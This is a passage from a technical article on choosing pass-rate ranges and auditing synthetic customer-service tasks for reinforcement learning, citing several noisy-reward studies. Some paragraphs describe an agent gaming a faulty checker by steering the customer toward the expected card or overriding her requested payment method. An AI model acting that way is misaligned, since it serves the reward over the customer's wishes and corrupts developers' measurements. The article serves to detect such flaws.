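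Some developers filter tasks before training, keeping only those whose measured pass rate lies between two bounds. *DRIFT* (2026) chose bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 to ensure that at least 80% of groups would be mixed; within that range, the share is at least 83.2%. Others filter during training. ASTRA discards uniform groups, keeps collecting rollouts until it has a full batch of mixed ones, and stores any surplus for the next batch.

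The case for doing either is mainly about compute. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) also reports a correlation of −0.86 between models' performance during training and the share of their problems that had no successes. This is weak evidence that the failed groups caused the poor performance, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

### Why a pass-rate range favours ambiguity

Version B of Ana's booking has a pass rate of 0.45 because the customer names the expected card only half the time. A group of eight rollouts on it includes both passes and failures 99% of the time, more often than a group on any sound task in the invented pool.

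The next table shows the results of applying a range filter to that pool, keeping only tasks with two to six successes in eight rollouts. Here, 50 of the 200 invalid blueprints resemble version B and the other 150 always fail. The last column shows the results for the stronger agent, whose pass rates on the sound tasks are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3, if it makes no mistakes of its own on the ambiguous bookings.

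| Kind of task | In the pool | Mixed groups, original agent | Kept, original agent | Kept, stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, easy | 480 | 83% | 238 | 27 |
| Sound, medium | 240 | 94% | 178 | 178 |
| Sound, hard | 80 | 34% | 5 | 59 |
| Ambiguous, like version B | 50 | 99% | 46 | 46 |
| Always failing | 150 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The filter removes the 150 tasks that always fail, as intended. But it keeps 92% of the ambiguous blueprints and only 53% of the sound ones, so the ambiguous share rises from 5% of the pool to 10% of the training tasks. Keeping only tasks with three to five successes raises that share to 15%. An inspector looking for ambiguity would flag this same range.

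A stronger agent makes the problem worse. Its pass rates on easy, sound tasks rise above the range, while those on ambiguous tasks stay near 0.5. As a result, the ambiguous share of the kept tasks reaches 15%, even with the wider range. The same thing happens during training as the agent improves.

### What the agent learns from a faulty reward

Suppose four of eight rollouts on version B pass. The other four fail even though the agent charged the gift card, as the customer asked, so the update makes that correct choice less likely. Over many groups, these errors partly cancel, because a correct booking earns a reward half the time and an incorrect one almost never does. The average update therefore still favours correct bookings, but about half as strongly.

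*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this balance mathematically. Whether the agent improves depends on the rate at which correct work earns the reward minus the rate at which wrong work earns it. If the difference is positive, errors only slow learning, but if it is negative, the agent gets worse. The difference is about 0.5 for version B and −1 for version C, where the correct price scores 0 and the undercharged one scores 1.

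GRPO magnifies version C's error when undercharging is rare. If one rollout in eight undercharges Ana, it gets an advantage of 0.875, while the seven that charge the right price get −0.125 each. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the undercharging rollout's advantage to about 2.6. Reinforcement learning on this group pushes the agent away from the seven good rollouts as well as toward the bad one, whereas fine-tuning would only add the bad one to the data.

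The average understates the harm from Version B, because the agent may learn to influence Ana's random choice of payment method or ignore it. It could ask "Shall I put this on your credit card?" instead of asking how she wants to pay, and a cooperative simulator would often agree. It could also charge the credit card after Ana has asked for the gift card, and the checker would pass it. These habits bring an overall advantage if the generator usually picks the credit card for the reference actions in ambiguous tasks, but not if it picks gift cards about as often.

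In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. With error rates of up to 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training on clean rewards, and at 30% it stayed within about two. They warn that their confidence intervals include larger losses, and that these results don't show that training tolerates such errors in general.

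Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier claim that a model trained on entirely wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those, training on wrong answers lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 9% compared with clean data. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

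The two papers disagree less than their titles would lead a reader to expect. With 10% of the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5%, close to Plesner and colleagues' results. The more important difference is the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors during training, so mistakes about the same problem could cancel out, whereas a wrong answer in Zhu and Kang's data is wrong every time the problem comes up. Version B is closer to the redrawn errors, because the simulated customer chooses a card afresh in each conversation, and version C is closer to the fixed ones.

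Zhu and Kang's wrong answers also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. This resembles a pipeline in which related models write and attempt the blueprints. Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to a loop in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make. When given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than before training.

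They then tested human errors using BIRD, a data set of questions that ask a model to write a database query. They corrected 372 of 600 sampled questions (62%) and trained five models on both the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5% to 12% lower when trained on the original questions. A lower fault rate would presumably reduce scores less. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training on faulty blueprints, because BIRD's errors come from ambiguous wording and wrong reference solutions.

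Adjusting the algorithm may not fix the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two corrections based on how often a checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and both improved reasoning in the paper's experiments. But when Zhu and Kang made half the answers wrong, one of these corrections did about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3% worse than training with clean data on MATH-500. They argue that such corrections assume random errors with known rates, whereas real errors depend on the question. Skipping groups in which every rollout gets the same reward didn't help either, probably because a wrong reference answer that the model sometimes gives produces a group with mixed rewards, which isn't skipped.

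In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Wrongly accepted work is more dangerous if the model can learn to produce it, and can make training stall or collapse even when it is rare at first. An undercharged booking that passes 10% of the time is an example.

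More consistent simulation can remove some of the randomness. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the tools, so the same call could return different results and the same action could lead to opposite training updates.

Their simulator therefore keeps a table of the task's earlier calls and results, about 30 entries on average, and reuses a result when the agent makes an equivalent call.

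A pipeline could treat the simulated customer the same way, storing the first answer to any question that the instruction doesn't cover and reusing it throughout the group. In version B, all eight customers would name the same card. The task would then either behave like version A, with a pass rate of 0.9, or fail every time and give no signal. Lyu and colleagues tested the idea only on tools, so these predictions about simulated customers are guesses.

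### Filters that developers have published

DeepSeek's rule for choosing synthetic agent tasks has a very low lower bound and no stated upper bound. In DeepSeek-V3.2's pipeline, an agent fills a database, writes tools for it, and proposes a simple task with a solution and a checking program. It then gradually makes the task harder. One published example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou, with spending limits that depend on the hotel's price. If the checking program rejects the solution, the agent may rewrite either one.

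DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the resulting tasks and kept only those with a non-zero pass@100. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The report does not include the number of tasks DeepSeek removed, so the share that failed the filter is unknown.

With 100 attempts, a sound but hard task is likely to be kept. The chance is 99.4% if its pass rate is 0.05 and 63% if its pass rate is 0.01. But a task with a wrong blueprint can also be kept if the agent passes it by mistake once in 100 attempts. The trip-planning example at least avoids version B's problem, because the request is complete from the start and the checking program accepts any plan that meets the conditions.

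The tasks were hard for models at the time. On 50 sampled tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded in 12% of attempts, and GPT-5, the best closed model, succeeded in 62%. Given four attempts per task, they solved 26% and 82% of the tasks at least once. If every task had a pass rate of 0.12, four attempts would have solved about 40% of them, so V3.2-Exp must have solved a few tasks fairly often and most of them rarely or never. Many groups of eight rollouts would therefore have given such a model no training signal at first.

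Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone raised scores on τ²-bench and two other tool-use benchmarks, while training only on coding and search tasks did not. This is good evidence that the tasks are useful, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because DeepSeek reports no run on the unfiltered tasks.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions to each mathematics question and removed questions whose solutions were all right or all wrong. They were training a model to judge solutions, so they wanted both right and wrong examples for the same question. During reinforcement learning, they also dropped groups in which every judgment earned the same reward. With eight samples per blueprint, the rule for filtering questions would keep almost every blueprint like version B and about 57% of those like version C, if the agent undercharges 10% of the time.

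*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process that relies less on counts. DeepSeek judges each task by its difficulty and correctness, and audits it again whenever a new training run produces rollouts. For coding tasks, several agents attempt the task, and a separate inspection agent reads the environment and their rollouts. It looks for factual errors, broken environments, tests that don't match the description, and ways to cheat. A repair agent then fixes the faults and adjusts tests that are too easy or too difficult, and the task goes through verification again.

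Reading the rollouts could catch an ambiguous task that a range filter would keep. Adjusting tests because they are too difficult has the same risk as rewriting a task until an agent passes. DeepSeek doesn't report how many tasks the inspection rejected or how often the repairs were correct.

Published filters for customer-service agents are mostly about the quality of the task, not its pass rate:

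- Chen and colleagues keep only conversations with the maximum score for fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they use the same checker as the reward, and they describe no pass-rate range.
- Lyu and colleagues have a strong model attempt each of their tool-use tasks, and drop the task if the attempts leave too many of its planned steps undone. Their customers deliberately withhold details, but a private note supplies the missing facts when the agent asks.
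- *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), which covers general tool use, kept 304 synthetic tasks on which a much larger model, Kimi-K2, scored above 5 for task fulfilment. Its developers wanted to avoid the noisy rewards that come from tasks even strong agents can't complete.

Lyu and colleagues and ASTRA also give partial credit, such as for the share of subtasks completed. Rewards can then differ within a group even when no rollout fully succeeds, so fewer hard tasks need to be discarded. However, partial credit can't correct a wrong reference, and it gives the agent more ways to earn reward from it.

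Whatever range a developer chooses, they should check that the tasks are valid before applying it. *T1* (2026), a project on command-line tasks, audited 15,000 candidates on eight dimensions, giving the most weight to whether the instruction matches the checker. It accepted 5,902, classed 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. It then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. This kind of audit checks whether the agent could have known what the checker requires, a test that version B fails.

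### Retesting as the agent improves

A pass rate measured before training soon goes out of date. A task's pass rate may rise from 0.05 to 0.3 after some training, which raises its chance of producing a mixed group from 34% to 94%. Tasks at 0.8 may reach 0.99 and stop being useful. Unsolved tasks are therefore worth setting aside, rather than deleting, and retrying with later versions of the agent.

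Before setting a task aside, the developer should check whether the rollout limits caused the failures. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a group of eight failed attempts at one problem. Four used up their 8,192-token budget without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three wrote incorrect programs. A standard filter would have discarded the group, although a larger budget might have changed the result.

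*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) points out that parked tasks will seem to improve when retested even if the agent has learned nothing, because a recorded pass rate of 0 can only stay the same or rise. In the invented pool, 67 sound tasks have no successes in the first eight rollouts, but their pass rate would average about 10% in a second eight with the same agent. To measure real progress, the developer can run the old and new agents on the same parked tasks and compare the results.

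As the agent improves, it solves more of the valid tasks while the invalid ones stay unsolved, just as when a stronger model reruns the tasks. Inspecting the tasks that are still unsolved is therefore more worthwhile late in training than before it.

Comparing tasks with similar tools, policy rules and numbers of write calls makes outliers in pass rate easy to find. Suppose 20 blueprints involve the same bag-fee rule, and during training the agent's pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 on 18 of them but stays at 0 on the other two. The agent has evidently learned the rule, so the failures must have another cause, which may be an extra condition that makes those two tasks harder or a wrong reference.

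Starting the model partway through a correct solution can also make an unsolved task solvable. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the model then had both successes and failures within a group of attempts on a substantial share of previously unsolved mathematics problems. A customer-service pipeline could similarly start the agent after the first few steps of a conversation, once someone has checked the reference actions.

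Tasks whose pass rate stays in the middle deserve the same attention as those that stay at zero. When the agent reaches a pass rate of 0.9 on most bookings, version B will still be near 0.5. Three groups of eight rollouts from late in training are enough to tell the two apart. Flagging tasks with at most 16 successes in these 24 rollouts would catch 97% of tasks with a pass rate of 0.5 and only 0.2% of those at 0.9. Training already produces these rollouts, but the pipeline has to save each group's results, not just the latest pass rate.

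This test fails if the agent has learned to steer customers towards the expected card, because version B's pass rate then rises along with the others. If a task's pass rate suddenly rises after a long time near 0.5, it is worth reading a few transcripts, especially to check whether the agent still asks an open question about payment.
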